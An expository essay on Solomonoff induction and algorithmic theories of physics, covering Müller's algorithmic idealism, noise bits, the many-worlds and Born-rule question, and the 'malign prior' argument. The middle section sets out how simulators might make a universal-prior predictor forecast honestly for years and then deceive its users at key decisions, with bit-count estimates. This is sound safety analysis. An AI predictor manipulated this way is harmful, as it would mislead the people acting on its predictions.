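| −1 | none | −1 | −1 |

When the instruction is "none", Alice returns to the state she was in before the run. Her future depends only on that state, so she can't discover that she has been in it before, and she remembers only the runs that gave her a result. With setting 0, these come from the top and bottom rows, where Bob's result always equals hers. With setting 1, they come from the middle rows, where his result equals hers if he chose 0 and is the opposite if he chose 1. The averages are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which gives a total of 4.

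A similar effect in experiments is called the detection loophole, in which detectors miss some particles and so produce a misleading sample. Müller also argues that Alice's results must obey no-signalling. Otherwise she could tell from them whether she had repeated a run, and her future would then depend on more than her present state.

This shows that a Bell violation is possible under his assumptions, but not that we should expect one. A total of 4 is also more than quantum theory allows. Müller has become more cautious about the result. The abstract of a 2019 version stated that the theory "predicts" Bell violations and no-signalling, while the published abstract of *Law without law* says only that they "might be understood as consequences" of it. In 2026, Müller called the result preliminary because it rests on too many assumptions, and he listed the treatment of forgetting and the derivation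 of quantum phenomena as the two main open problems.

### Chances without definite values

For any particular state, we can choose a universal machine that makes the chance of the next bit almost anything between 0 and 1. Leuenberger would allow only the simplest machines, but Müller accepts every universal machine and counts a statement as a prediction only if it holds for all of them. *Law without law* defends this with an imaginary conversation. A physicist trained in Newtonian physics complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities, and a quantum physicist replies that nature doesn't contain enough structure to fix the results. A third physicist then says that nature doesn't contain enough structure to fix the probabilities either.

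This has the advantage that the way we encode experiences as bits doesn't matter. If we swapped every 0 and 1, for example, the set of allowed priors would stay the same. But the theory then gives no definite probability for most of the cases that motivated it. Changing the machine can easily turn a probability of 1/2 into 1/3, so Müller's theory can't settle Dai's example of repeated copying or give the dying patient a percentage. Its firm results concern what happens as a record grows without limit, whereas human records are finite.

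### Can anyone test it?

In the slides for a talk, also called *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller separates public experiments, whose results anyone can check, from private ones, whose results perhaps only the participant can observe. His examples of private experiments include being duplicated, being simulated and dying. The theory agrees with ordinary physics about public experiments in the long run, provided that a computer can calculate the probabilities physics gives, so almost all of its distinctive predictions concern private experiments. Müller notes that everyone will eventually carry out one of these experiments by dying, but they may not remember what it was testing.

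Public evidence could still count against the theory. A Solomonoff predictor gives some probability to a fair coin turning permanently to heads. That probability would normally express only the predictor's uncertainty, but in Müller's theory it is a real chance that the apparent law will break. Müller agrees that if the theory predicted large fluctuations in the laws of nature, their absence would refute it. The absence of breaks like the coin's does not refute it, because Kraft's inequality keeps their total probability small. A finished version of the theory that predicted only classical correlations would also fail.

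Müller argues that we should believe the theory's private predictions because its public ones are correct. So far, the successful public predictions are very general ones, that an observer should find simple, probabilistic laws and a simple beginning. A simplicity prior over whole universes leads to the same predictions without implying that Charlie will be spared the rabbit.

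## Who pays for random events the observer never sees

The noise argument for local predictors is based on the assumption that a universe program must list about 10^90 random results, most of which the observer never sees. The penalty for listing the unseen results disappears once we add up the weights of all the programs that lead to the same observations.

### A thousand flips, ten of them seen

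Suppose a universe's whole history is 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and an observer sees ten of them. Stating the laws takes *a* bits, and an address of *c* bits specifies which ten flips to copy out. A program that contains the laws, the address and the results of all the flips is *a* + *c* + 1,000 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−(*a* + *c* + 1,000)).

The ten results that the observer saw have to be right, but the other 990 can be anything. There are therefore 2^990 programs of this kind that print the observer's data, and together they weigh

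2^990 × 2^(−(a+c+1000)) = 2^(−(a+c+10)).

A local predictor of b bits treats the ten results as fair flips and ignores the rest of the universe, so its weight is 2^(−(b+10)). The ten visible flips reduce the total weight of the universe programs by the same factor as the local predictor's, and the 990 unseen flips leave that total unchanged. The universe programs are therefore favored only if a + c is smaller than b. Each further unseen flip would halve the weight of every universe program but double the number of programs that fit, so even 10^90 unseen flips would not change the total.

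Hutter's probabilistic formula gives the same answer by summing over possible universes, without identifying which history is real. Each of the 2^1000 histories has probability 2^(−1000), and 2^990 of them contain the ten observed results, so the observations have probability 2^(−10), which corresponds to ten noise bits.

An event counts as unseen only if it makes no difference to the data. Suppose that 20 of the other 990 flips must all land heads for the observer's planet to form. Then only 2^970 histories fit the data, and the total weight drops to 2^(−(a+c+30)), even though nobody watched those 20 flips. A local predictor may also need the extra 20 bits, because the planet shows up in the data and the predictor has to account for it. The universe program may need fewer. If a planet could form in many millions of places, an address that searched for one would almost certainly succeed,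 and the 20 bits would be replaced by the code for the search plus the bits needed to choose among the planets it found.

The program does not have to encode events that come after the last observation. In Hutter's formal scheme, the universe program runs only until it has written the bit that the observer program needs.

### Counting only the shortest program

Many arguments about universes and addresses compare single programs. Hutter's rule for deterministic theories, for example, selects the shortest pair of universe and address that fits the observations. If only one program counts, there is no sum over programs in which the unseen flips could cancel. The flips still hardly matter, because the coding theorem shows that when many long programs produce the same output, a short program produces it too.

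The proof builds the short program. Let m(x) be the combined weight of all programs that print x and stop. A computer can run every program in parallel and keep a running total for each string. Whenever the total for a string first exceeds 2^(−k), for some whole number k, the computer gives that string a codeword of k + 1 bits. The weights of all the codewords for x then add up to at most m(x), and those for all strings add up to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality there is room for every codeword. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. A program made of that codeword and the instructions for this procedure prints x, so

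−log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + constant.

In the toy universe, the existence of the 2^990 long programs therefore implies that there is a single program of about a + c + 10 bits, plus the constant. The match is slightly looser for the universal prior M, which counts programs whose output only has to begin with x. Hutter notes that it holds within a constant for most strings, but only within a logarithmic term for some.

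The program in the proof is strange because it runs all other programs and tracks which outputs accumulate weight. A more natural short program contains the laws, the address, a pseudorandom generator and a 13-bit seed. Each seed expands into 1,000 flips, and about one seed in 1,024 matches the ten flips the observer sees. There are 8,192 possible seeds, so the chance that none of them works is about 1 in 3,000. A program with a matching seed almost certainly gets the full sequence of unseen flips wrong, but its score doesn't depend on them.

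A program that uses a generator to reproduce the first ten flips will be wrong about half the time on later flips, although it predicts each one with certainty. It can fit the first ten results even if nature doesn't use that generator. Hutter warns that programs with entirely different predictions can be nearly as numerous as those equivalent to the shortest one, and says that keeping every program that fits and weighting it by length avoids the problem. The shortest program is still a good guide to the total weight, even though it predicts the next random event poorly.

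### Scoring rules that do charge for unseen events

Some ways of scoring programs prevent the cancellation. The simplest is to require a program to reproduce the whole universe. When justifying the preference for short programs, Hutter assumes for simplicity that observers see their whole universe. In the toy universe, such an observer would have seen all 1,000 flips, and the matching programs would weigh only 2^(−(a+c+1000)).

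This would be the right score for someone who wanted to know which complete history had occurred. Schmidhuber is correct that any particular history is extremely improbable if chance is real. After seeing ten flips, the observer should give each possible sequence of results for the other 990 a probability of 2^(−990). But the observer's inability to guess those results isn't evidence against the laws that produced them.

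The cancellation also depends on the exact rate at which length reduces weight. Suppose that every extra bit divided a program's weight by four. The universe programs would then add up to

2^990 × 4^(−(a+c+1000)) = 2^(−(2a+2c+1010)),

while the local predictor would have 2^(−(2b+20)). The difference includes 990 bits for the unseen flips. The Speed Prior has this effect because it counts length twice. On top of its penalty for slow computation, it charges about one bit for every random result that a program reads, whether or not the observer ever sees it. A program that expands a short seed avoids the charge.

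A participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested a steeper discount for a different reason, to favor short hypotheses that give probabilities over long ones that store the random digits. If the discount applies only to the description of a probability distribution, and not to the probabilities it assigns, the unseen flips cancel again. The two forms of the universal prior are equivalent under the ordinary discount but not under a steeper one.

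### One chance event, five records

Randomness can still favour a program that generates an event once over one that generates each of the event's traces separately. Suppose a laboratory measures 20 quantum bits and publishes the resulting number. The observer sees it on the laboratory's screen, in a printed report, in a newspaper, on a colleague's slide and in an old photograph. A program that treats each sighting as a fresh draw from about a million possible numbers needs 20 bits every time, or 100 in all. A program in which one measurement causes all five records needs only 20.

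The code that connects the records also takes bits, but it appears once and works for every event of the same kind. If each event saves 80 bits, 200 of them would save 16,000 bits, which is Hutter's lower estimate for the whole of physics. Hutter similarly points out that one program containing two modern theories is almost always shorter than two separate programs, because nearly all modern theories share some mathematics.

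A local predictor can save the same number of bits if it has a memory. Once the number has appeared, the predictor can give it a higher probability of appearing again. Any joint probability for five records can be split into a probability for the first, a probability for the second given the first, and so on, with the same total number of bits. To do this, the local predictor needs a short rule for which records go together.

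Such a rule is harder to write when no record is an exact copy of the event. Suppose nobody sees a coin land, but five instruments report the result and each is right nine times in ten. Coded separately, the reports take five bits. A program that treats them as noisy reports of one hidden flip needs about 3.3 bits on average. To match this, a local predictor has to keep something equivalent to an estimate of the hidden result and update it as each report arrives. It would have to do the same for the weather, for other people's intentions and for wars reported in several newspapers. A predictor that did all this well would be modelling much of the world it was supposed to leave out.

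### How finely to simulate the world

Some hidden causes aren't worth including in the program. A cup of tea contains nearly 10^25 molecules, and a thermometer in it gives one reading at a time. A simple cooling law predicts those readings to within the thermometer's error. A simulation of every molecule has to average over their unknown starting positions and any random events in their collisions. If it ends up with the same probabilities for the readings, it needs as many noise bits as the cooling law. Specifying the starting positions would take far more bits than it could ever save in encoding the readings.

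When two programs predict equally well, only their lengths matter. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists four ways for a program to predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the entire Earth, the entire universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. Xu thinks simulating the universe may well take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, because the universe started in a simpler state, although finding the right person in it is harder.

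An Earth program needn't list every grain of sand, which weakens this argument. It can draw the unseen details at random, and they cancel as the 990 flips did. But it needs a rule for drawing them, because the coastlines, languages, fossils and childhood memories in a plausible Earth have to fit together. A program that runs the whole history gets this consistency from the laws of physics.

Hutter's figures leave it unclear whether a coarse model or a physics program would be shorter. A 50,000-bit coarse model that predicted perfectly well would get more weight than a physics program of 160,000 bits, but less than one of 16,000.

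Predicting equally well is a strict requirement, however. Even a coarse model with zero length would lose to the 160,000-bit physics program if it wasted more than 160,000 bits over an eighty-year life, or about one bit every four hours. Noise hides the microscopic details of tea well enough for a coarse model to meet that standard. A coarse model seems much less likely to meet it for someone who uses a phone, has medical scans and reads about experiments, because it would need many special rules for the cases where small-scale physics affects what that person observes.

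The best program should contain at least the parts of the world that left connected traces in the data. It may also contain much that makes no difference to the observer. Once the program includes the laws, distant galaxies add nothing to its length, and leaving them out could take an extra instruction.

### Data supplied by the inhabitants of another universe

Xu's fourth option comes from an argument by Christiano. Some very short programs simulate simple universes, such as a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule. If intelligent life evolves in one, its inhabitants may eventually learn that their universe has a short description. They could work out that some programs in the universal prior simulate their universe and output the contents of an easily described place, for instance a single cell at regular intervals. By changing what that cell contains, they would control what those programs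 predict.

The inhabitants of the simple universe might use this to gain influence elsewhere. Suppose that people in our universe feed the data from a camera to a machine that predicts with the universal prior, and then act on its predictions. The inhabitants simulate our universe, find the camera and write its data into their cell. Their program predicts the camera's data correctly for years, so the machine gives it more weight. When we face an important decision, they write whatever will lead us to do what they want.

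One LessWrong commenter objected that a program that predicts honestly and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Christiano replied that the program contains only a few rules and a place to read from. It needs no instructions for deceiving anyone, he said, because the inhabitants decide to deceive. The commenter withdrew the objection.

Xu estimates that a simple universe of this kind might take about 16 bytes to describe. That covers the rules of the Game of Life, a well-known grid universe, plus a starting pattern and a cell to read. The rules alone take as little as six bytes in a terse programming language. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for the total. He puts the information that the predictor has seen by the time of an important decision at a million bytes or more, which seems to leave the simulators plenty of room.

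Most of that room disappears when we separate out the noise. By Hutter's figures, the laws of physics and one person's address take between about 2,000 and 20,000 bytes. Nearly all of the million bytes would therefore be the results of chance events that show up in the data, and the simulators can't predict those either. If the camera films the million photons, they can spread their predictions evenly over all 2^1,000,000 possible records, and specifying ours then takes a million bits. If they instead predict a single record, the chance that it is ours is 2^(−1,000,000). Either way, they need as many bits for the noise as an honest program does, and they need none for events the camera never records.

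The same holds if the results differ between branches. The simulators would have to weight our branches by the Born rule. If a mirror let through two thirds of the light, treating both results as equally likely would waste about 0.08 bits per photon, or 82,000 bits over a million photons.

Another commenter suspected that the simulators face a double cost, because they have to find a simple place in their own universe as well as guess our universe, our random results and the camera's position. Christiano replied that an honest program also has to specify our universe, the results and the position. The simulators' advantage is that they can skip places where nobody is using the universal prior for anything important. If this saves them g bits, the totals are

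honest universe program = L(laws) + L(address) + noise

simulators' program = s + d + L(laws) + L(address) − g + noise,

where s is the length of the simulators' universe and of the instructions for reading it, and d measures how unlikely they are to try. The noise drops out, and the simulators win if g is greater than s + d.

Christiano gives the example of a world in which one string in a quadrillion matters, which makes g about 50 bits. Xu suggests a factor of a million to a billion for concentrating on people whose version of the prior gives the simulators' universe a short description, and another factor of a thousand for concentrating on important decisions. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, well short of the 128 bits in his 16-byte universe, so the argument requires saving more bits.

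The address might provide them. A program that reads a camera directly needs code to recognise the camera in the raw output of a physics simulation, whereas the simulators can find it by looking and thinking, which adds nothing to their program's length. In a review below Xu's post, one researcher said the simulators' main advantage comes from these "bridge rules", the instructions that link the laws of physics to what a sensor records.

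### How many bits do the simulators need?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen thought that the simulators would fail because they could not know how to send anything. A simulated universe exists on the machine's work tape, and the output tape is write-only, so the simulators can't tell from anything in their universe what the machine has written. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0 in the same situation.

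Christiano answered that the simulators needn't know which machine they are in. They can write the same message in many conspicuous places and ignore the machines they can't influence. If they encode 1s and 0s as light of two frequencies, it doesn't matter that some machine might read the code the wrong way round, because that machine would have got the whole record wrong and the predictor would already have discarded it. The simulators need only ensure that the machines they can control have more combined weight than those that read our camera directly.

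Cohen also proposed a different rival. If it helps to concentrate on important predictions, a program could do so directly. It would take the universal prior, keep only the strings that matter to important decisions, and predict from those. No inhabitants would be involved, so nobody would have a motive to deceive. This program gets the same saving of g bits, so the contest is between the length of that instruction and s + d. Cohen gave his best guesses in bits, with ranges for where he thought they might end up after another hour's work:

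| Requirement | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 10–50 | 18 |
| The machine has not yet begun its output | 10–30 | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 8–35 | 15 |
| They later turn to deception | 1–12 | 5 |
| Direct program, without inhabitants | 18–100 | 30 |

The five steps total 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. If these guesses are right, the direct program has 2^66 (roughly 10^20) times as much weight.

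Christiano thought a single step should replace the first three. A program could scan many possible worlds for a pattern someone had made to attract attention, and he expected this to be simpler than scanning for important predictions. He also pointed out that the last two steps, which total 20 bits, imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries, which he found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". Cohen then reduced his guess for the third step from 40 bits to 25. His first impression was that the two kinds of scan differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

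Neither list includes our noise, nor needs to. But margins this small depend heavily on the choice of universal machine, and they leave the simulators almost no room for careless prediction. An honest universe program can run for any length of time without needing more bits. The simulators have to build computers, and an exact simulation of our history might take resources they would rather use for something else. A coarse model that lost one bit a day would erase a 50-bit lead in 50 days. Christiano regarded this as the hardest part of the simulators' task. He conceded that if exact historical simulations predict much better and take a great deal of computation, the universal prior might be harmless once it has been updated on real data. Xu suggests exploiting this difficulty by using precise historical data to choose the predictor's universal machine.

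Another reviewer of Xu's post appealed to the convergence theorem, which implies that simulators who repeatedly mislead us must lose their influence. The theorem fails if the world contains the predictor itself and reacts to its predictions, because the predictor is uncomputable. Christiano replied that the simulators could also wait to mislead us until a decision where we never find out whether the prediction was right. Solomonoff's bound allows this because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

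*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* argues that much of this dispute is a distraction. If simple universes are uninhabited, or their inhabitants can't reach an easily described cell, the argument can rely instead on simulators in a universe like ours who run a great many simulations of predictors at critical moments. A commenter there doubted that the effect is real, because description lengths are very easy to miscalculate by intuition, but later reported a change of mind. These simulators still can't avoid the noise. If a predictor has watched the million photons, a billion simulations with independent results would cover at most a billion of the 2^1,000,000 possible records.

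## Whether many-worlds branching saves any description length

Adding up the weights of all programs removes the penalty for random events that leave no trace, but the results the observer recorded still need noise bits. Many-worlds seems to save those bits too, because the Schrödinger equation is deterministic. A program containing only the equation and the initial state of the universe generates every branch, including the one with the observer's notebook, without listing any results.

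### A simple whole with complicated parts

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that the universe may well contain almost none. He assumes that the early universe had a short description, for instance because its state was the same in every place and every direction. Under the uncertainty principle, matter cannot be perfectly smooth, so even this state was a superposition of slightly different densities. Gravity magnified the differences until the state contained one branch in which the Earth formed here and another in which it formed a metre further north. The state as a whole kept its symmetry and its short description. A description of a single branch is much longer because it has to include the positions of the stars.

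Tegmark compares this with a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The whole interval takes a few words to describe, but a typical number in it has endless digits with no pattern. Similarly, if an experimenter measures n atoms, each with two equally likely outcomes, the final state contains all 2^n possible records and is no more complex than the initial state. A typical single record takes n bits to describe. If collapse is real, each measurement adds a bit to the description of the state, and Tegmark accepts that his argument fails in that case.

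A common complaint about many-worlds is that its vast number of unseen worlds violates Occam's razor. In *Decoherence is Simple*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that a simplicity prior penalises the code that generates the worlds, not the number of worlds.

In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković objects that physics deals only with the information inside one branch, because nobody has data about the whole. He compares Tegmark's universe to a library of all possible books. One short rule describes the library, but any particular book still has a long description. He adds that the whole stays simple only if the quantum state always evolves deterministically, which it does not if black holes destroy information when they evaporate, as Stephen Hawking once proposed.

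Tegmark and Ćirković agree that the whole could be simple while each part is complicated. For Solomonoff induction, the relevant quantity is the one Ćirković uses, the complexity of a part, because a program has to produce one observer's data.

### A program that prints every record

Some LessWrong commenters concluded that many-worlds is not a hypothesis. The universal prior counts a program only if its output begins with the observer's data. A program that prints the whole quantum state has to put all the branches on one output tape, one after another or interleaved. The observer must then pick out the symbols that belong to their own branch. One commenter argued that this step adds complexity that people overlook because they do it by hand. Another claimed that we can rule out many-worlds as a hypothesis without choosing a universal machine, but added that this doesn't rule out the existence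 of other worlds.

A defender suggested that some of the bits for picking out a branch belong to reasoning that every observer has to do anyway, so they shouldn't count against a particular theory. The critic replied that if the bits for finding a branch weren't counted, a short program that runs every possible theory would score better than any theory of physics.

The critics are right that the equation and the initial state are not enough to specify the observer's data, but the same is true of a collapse theory. A program that prints the history of a single world starts with the early universe, and the observer's notebook appears only much later. Either program becomes a hypothesis about the observer's data once it includes an address that locates those data in its output. One critic allowed that the shortest program might contain the many-worlds code plus further instructions that produce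 a single record, which he called the Copenhagen interpretation. A defender could call the same program many-worlds with an address, and the universal prior would give it the same weight under either name.

### Where the bits go

Suppose an observer measures 1,000 atoms, and the Born rule gives each a 0.9 probability of yielding 1 and a 0.1 probability of yielding 0. A typical record has about 900 ones and 100 zeros. Each 1 adds 0.152 noise bits and each 0 adds 3.32, for a total of about 469.

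If collapse is real, the program lists the results, and a code suited to the odds needs 469 bits for the list.

Under many-worlds, these bits go into the branch address, which can be written as a binary number between 0 and 1. The first measurement divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a piece of length 0.9 for the branch with a 1 and a piece of length 0.1 for the branch with a 0. The second measurement divides each piece in the same proportions, and so on. After 1,000 measurements, the observer's branch has a piece of length 2^(−469), and specifying a point inside it takes about 469 binary digits.

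In pilot-wave theory, due to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and the quantum state guides their motion, without collapse or chance. Results look random because nobody knows exactly where the particles started. If squared amplitudes give the probabilities of the starting positions, they also give the probabilities of the positions at every later time. The starting positions that lead to this record therefore have a total probability of 2^(−469), so stating the positions precisely enough to get the record takes about 469 bits.

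| Theory | Fixed rules besides the Schrödinger equation | What the 469 bits specify |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | When collapse happens, and with what odds | The list of results |
| Many-worlds | How to weight branches and read a record from one | The branch |
| Pilot wave | How the state moves particles, and the odds of each starting position | The starting positions |

Branching therefore does not shorten the description of the measurement results. The three totals differ only in the length of the fixed rules, which each program includes once, regardless of how many measurements the observer makes.

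Nobody has written any of these programs in full, but their lengths could easily differ by only a little. A theory in which collapse is a physical process might need two extra constants, one for how often collapse happens and one for how sharply, which add 30 bits at Carroll's allowance of 15 bits per constant. Switching from one reasonable universal machine to another might change the difference in length by more than that. A programmer can also shorten a program without changing its predictions, and it would be odd if this made the theory more likely to be true.

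Experiments may eventually distinguish some of the theories. Ćirković describes a proposal by the physicist David Deutsch to run a human-level mind on a quantum computer, let it observe a result, and then merge the two branches. Interference would show that both results had occurred. Until then, someone using a simplicity prior can compare the theories only by their program lengths.

The choice of weights matters far more than the choice of interpretation. If the address treats the two results of each measurement equally, every record takes 1,000 bits, which is 531 more than with Born weights. Even if the Born rule took 100 more bits to state than equal weighting, the shorter address would make up the difference after about 190 measurements. For the record of a million photons, both weightings give the same length because each photon's two results are equally likely.

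### Learning the Born rule

In his account of UDASSA, Christiano treats the rule for weighting branches as part of the laws of physics. He compares three procedures for finding an observer. Each computes the quantum state and selects a classical configuration, meaning a complete arrangement of everything in the universe.

- Algorithm A selects each configuration with a probability proportional to the squared size of its amplitude.
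- Algorithm B uses the size of the amplitude without squaring it.
- Algorithm C uses B to find a branch where a physicist is about to do an experiment, and then uses A for what the physicist sees.

A random seed selects a configuration, and the program then finds the experience inside it. An experience is more probable when more seeds lead to it.

For the atoms, the two amplitudes are about 0.95 and 0.32, a ratio of three to one. If both branches spread over equally many configurations, the results have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 under B. The record of 900 ones and 100 zeros then takes 574 bits to encode, 105 more than under A.

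Algorithm B does much worse on the world at large. Suppose one of two equally probable branches spreads over four times as many configurations as the other. Each of its amplitudes is half as large, so the branch gets twice the weight of the other under B. Under A, the two get equal weight. B therefore gives more weight to the parts of the quantum state that are most spread out. Christiano notes that almost all observations of stars fit A and almost none would fit B.

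C agrees with A about the experiment, but it has to specify when the rule changes. The extra bits this takes put it at the same disadvantage as the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads from some particular flip onwards. Christiano concludes that our reason for relying on the Born rule, as with any other law, is that it has worked in the past.

A commenter objected that this doesn't derive the Born rule, but Christiano doesn't claim that it does. He finds the fact that A describes us no more mysterious than the other laws of physics, though he suspects that A is also the more elegant rule. The Schrödinger equation changes a state much as a rotation turns an arrow. If a state with amplitudes 1 and 0 rotates to 0.6 and 0.8, the squares still add up to 1, but the amplitudes add up to 1.4. B must therefore rescale its probabilities at every moment, and in an infinite universe its total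 is infinite, so it gives no probabilities at all. Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, similarly holds that hardly any other probability rule makes mathematical sense given that the equation preserves sums of squares.

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, is less sure that we can learn the weights of branches from experience. Suppose you know that you are a simulated person on one of 2^2,000,000 computers, each of which shows you a different sequence of two million coin flips. Halfway through, two thirds of your flips have been heads. You should still give the next flip a probability of 1/2, because equally many computers continue each way. If branches were like these computers, we could learn nothing about future results from past frequencies, but Soares bets that they aren't. In Christiano's scheme, the difference is that equal weighting of branches is only one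 hypothesis among others, and the record of the atoms is strong evidence against it.

Soares also finds it strange that some observers count for less than others. He imagines a friend stepping into a duplicating machine. One copy comes out eating a candy bar and the other dies horribly. The survivor says not to worry, because a dial on the machine was set so that the other copy hardly happened. Amplitudes seem to be such a dial, except that decoherence prevents you from seeing the copy in the low-amplitude branch. In UDASSA, an address 30 bits longer would reduce that copy's weight by a factor of about a billion. Soares thinks this gives an answer but doesn't explain how anything can happen to a lesser degree.

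### Randall's derivation

Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, looks for a reason why the rule has to involve squares. A shorter version is in Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*. Imagine that a machine replaces you with three copies, two of whom will find a live cat and one a dead cat. Randall says that your probability of finding a live cat is 2/3, because we should count copies rather than kinds of experience. For observers inside a quantum state, he counts programs instead of copies. The probability of a possible next state is then proportional to

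2^(−ΔH),

where ΔH is the number of bits that have to be added to the shortest description of the present state to describe the next one.

Randall connects this formula, which does not itself involve quantum mechanics, to the theory by assuming that the best compression of an observer's state is a discrete Fourier transform. This transform represents data as a sum of waves and stores an amplitude for each wave. Many methods of compressing sound and images use similar transforms. Randall identifies the discrete Fourier transform with the solved form of the Schrödinger equation.

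He then argues that the weight of each next state depends only on that state, not on the set of alternatives we list it with. This property is called noncontextuality. A theorem by Andrew Gleason, later extended by Paul Busch, shows that squaring the amplitude is the only rule that has this property and gives probabilities that add up correctly.

For the atoms to have odds of 9 to 1, the description of the less likely result must be log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits longer than the other. But in Randall's scheme, descriptions use the same number of bits for each wave, so their lengths can differ only by a multiple of that number. If each wave takes one bit, the odds can be 8 to 1 or 16 to 1, but never 9 to 1. If each takes 16 bits, the smallest possible odds other than even are 65,536 to 1. Summing over all programs, as the universal prior does, could give intermediate odds, but Randall doesn't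 show that they would match the squared amplitudes.

The argument for noncontextuality also has a gap. A rule that gives every branch a weight of 1 meets Randall's requirement that each branch's weight depend only on that branch. Yet under this rule, if there are two branches and one of them splits in two, the probability of the other falls from 1/2 to 1/3. To exclude the rule, Randall needs the weights of the two new branches to add up to the weight of the old one, and nothing about description lengths guarantees that.

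Randall says he offers no new formal proof of the Born rule. He acknowledges that a fully worked example would be more convincing, and that if his framework is inconsistent, his argument "does not amount to much." *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (Randall, 2018) extends the approach to subjective probabilities by letting the programming language represent what an observer already knows. The squares still come from the Fourier assumption and Gleason's theorem, so this version has the same problems.

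### From a quantum state to a stream of observations

Even with the right weights, a quantum state is not yet a hypothesis that Solomonoff induction can use because, as Soares points out, a hypothesis must produce a stream of observations. A program can easily produce a single observation by sampling a configuration by the Born rule, going to some coordinates, and recording what an eye there would see. It is less clear what the program should do next.

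The program could sample again, but the second sample would be independent of the first. Soares says that an observer would then be constantly teleporting through the multiverse. Two independent samples agree about one atom with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the probability that they contain the same notebook after 1,000 atoms is 0.82^1,000, or less than 1 in 10^86. Each sample would look normal by itself, with memories that match its notebook, but the notebook would change from one moment to the next. To fit the stream of a real observer who rereads the whole notebook after every atom, the program would have to specify the entire branch again each time. This would take about 235,000 bits in total, compared with 469 for specifying the branch once.

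If the program instead took the sampled configuration as the new state of the universe and let it evolve, the observer would fly apart immediately. A configuration gives every particle an exact position, which leaves its speed completely uncertain. Even if the program located a hydrogen atom only to within 10^(−15) metres, roughly the size of its nucleus, the uncertainty in its speed would be at least 30,000 kilometres per second.

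Commenters replied that physicists have a standard method for this. After an observation, they discard only the parts of the state that are inconsistent with it, rescale the rest, and continue from there. Soares agreed that the right rule would almost certainly not record anything with infinite precision, and he didn't think the problem was fundamentally hard. But he argued that the quantum state, the Born rule and the observer's location don't determine what the program should discard.

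One commenter suggested decoherent histories, an approach that treats a whole sequence of observations at once. We choose the physical variables that represent the observer's eye and a set of distinguishable states for them. The program evolves the quantum state until the first observation, keeps the part that agrees with it, and repeats this with what remains for each later observation. The squared size of what is left is the probability of the whole sequence. For the record of the 1,000 atoms, this gives 2^(−469), so the program needs to specify the branch only once.

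These numbers behave like probabilities only if the different histories don't interfere. Suppose a photon can take two routes between a pair of half-silvered mirrors, and the routes meet again at the second mirror. If nothing records the route, the amplitudes can cancel at one exit, so that the photon always leaves by the other. If something does record it, the photon leaves by each exit half the time. Adding up the probabilities of the two routes therefore gives the wrong prediction when nothing records the route. It works for everyday observations because decoherence keeps different pasts from interfering noticeably.

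The approach still needs a rule for choosing the variables and the states to distinguish. The commenter who proposed it thought identifying a good "eye" was the harder part, and noted that physicists don't know in general which quantum theories produce classical-looking worlds. Another commenter pointed out that rigorously defining an eye would be very difficult in a classical universe too. Hutter's observer program also lacks such a rule. If a rule of fixed length is enough, it adds its bits only once.

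Soares guesses that the program should sample configurations by the Born rule and favour those from which it can easily read a remembered history. This would suit UDASSA, which assigns weights to single observer-moments. Algorithm A can sample a brain once, with all its memories, and never has to find the next moment. But then the theory doesn't determine which moment comes next. Dai made the same complaint about copying.

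In pilot-wave theory, particles follow continuous paths, so linking one moment to the next requires no further rule. One commenter recommended theories with a single history for this reason. The equation for the particles' motion makes the program longer, but it may also remove the need to specify which parts of the quantum state to keep. Nobody has calculated which effect is larger.

### Trading a branch for a place

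An address has to specify both a branch and a place, and in an infinite universe the place can supply some of the information that the branch otherwise would. In *Born in an Infinite Universe*, Aguirre and Tegmark (2010) consider an infinite space with the same statistical properties everywhere. Many versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, would produce such a space.

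Infinite size alone doesn't guarantee copies. As a LessWrong commenter put it, the real line is infinite but contains only one number 7. Aguirre and Tegmark also assume that a finite region has only finitely many possible configurations and that the same odds apply everywhere. Under these assumptions, every laboratory has infinitely many copies that carry out the same measurement. Aguirre and Tegmark cite an estimate that the nearest copy of our entire observable universe is at most 10^(10^115) metres away. Writing out a typical distance of that size would take more than 10^115 bits.

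If N indistinguishable observers each measure an atom, the Born rule gives a probability for every pattern of results across the N laboratories. But the physicist Don Page showed that the rule can't by itself give the probability of "the result that I will see", because "I" could be any of the observers. Aguirre and Tegmark also assume that you are equally likely to be each of them, which restores the usual probability of 0.9.

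With infinitely many laboratories, they argue, the Born rule becomes unnecessary. The combined state of N atoms contains 2^N patterns. Consider the patterns in which the share of ones differs from 0.9 by more than some small amount ε. The part of the state that contains them has a squared size of at most

2e^(−2ε²N).

For ε = 0.01 and 100,000 laboratories, this is about four billionths, and it shrinks to zero as N grows. Aguirre and Tegmark drop this part. In every branch that remains, 90% of the laboratories find a 1, and any finite pattern that occurs in one branch occurs somewhere in all the others, so nobody can tell from a finite set of statistics which branch it comes from. The observer's uncertainty about the next result becomes uncertainty about which laboratory they are in.

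Specifying a place instead of a branch doesn't shorten the address. About one laboratory in 2^469 contains the observer's exact record of 1,000 atoms. If we number the laboratories, the first match will typically have a number about 469 binary digits long, and marking where the number ends takes a few more bits. Counting laboratories equally also gives the Born probabilities, whereas counting branches equally gave an address of 1,000 bits.

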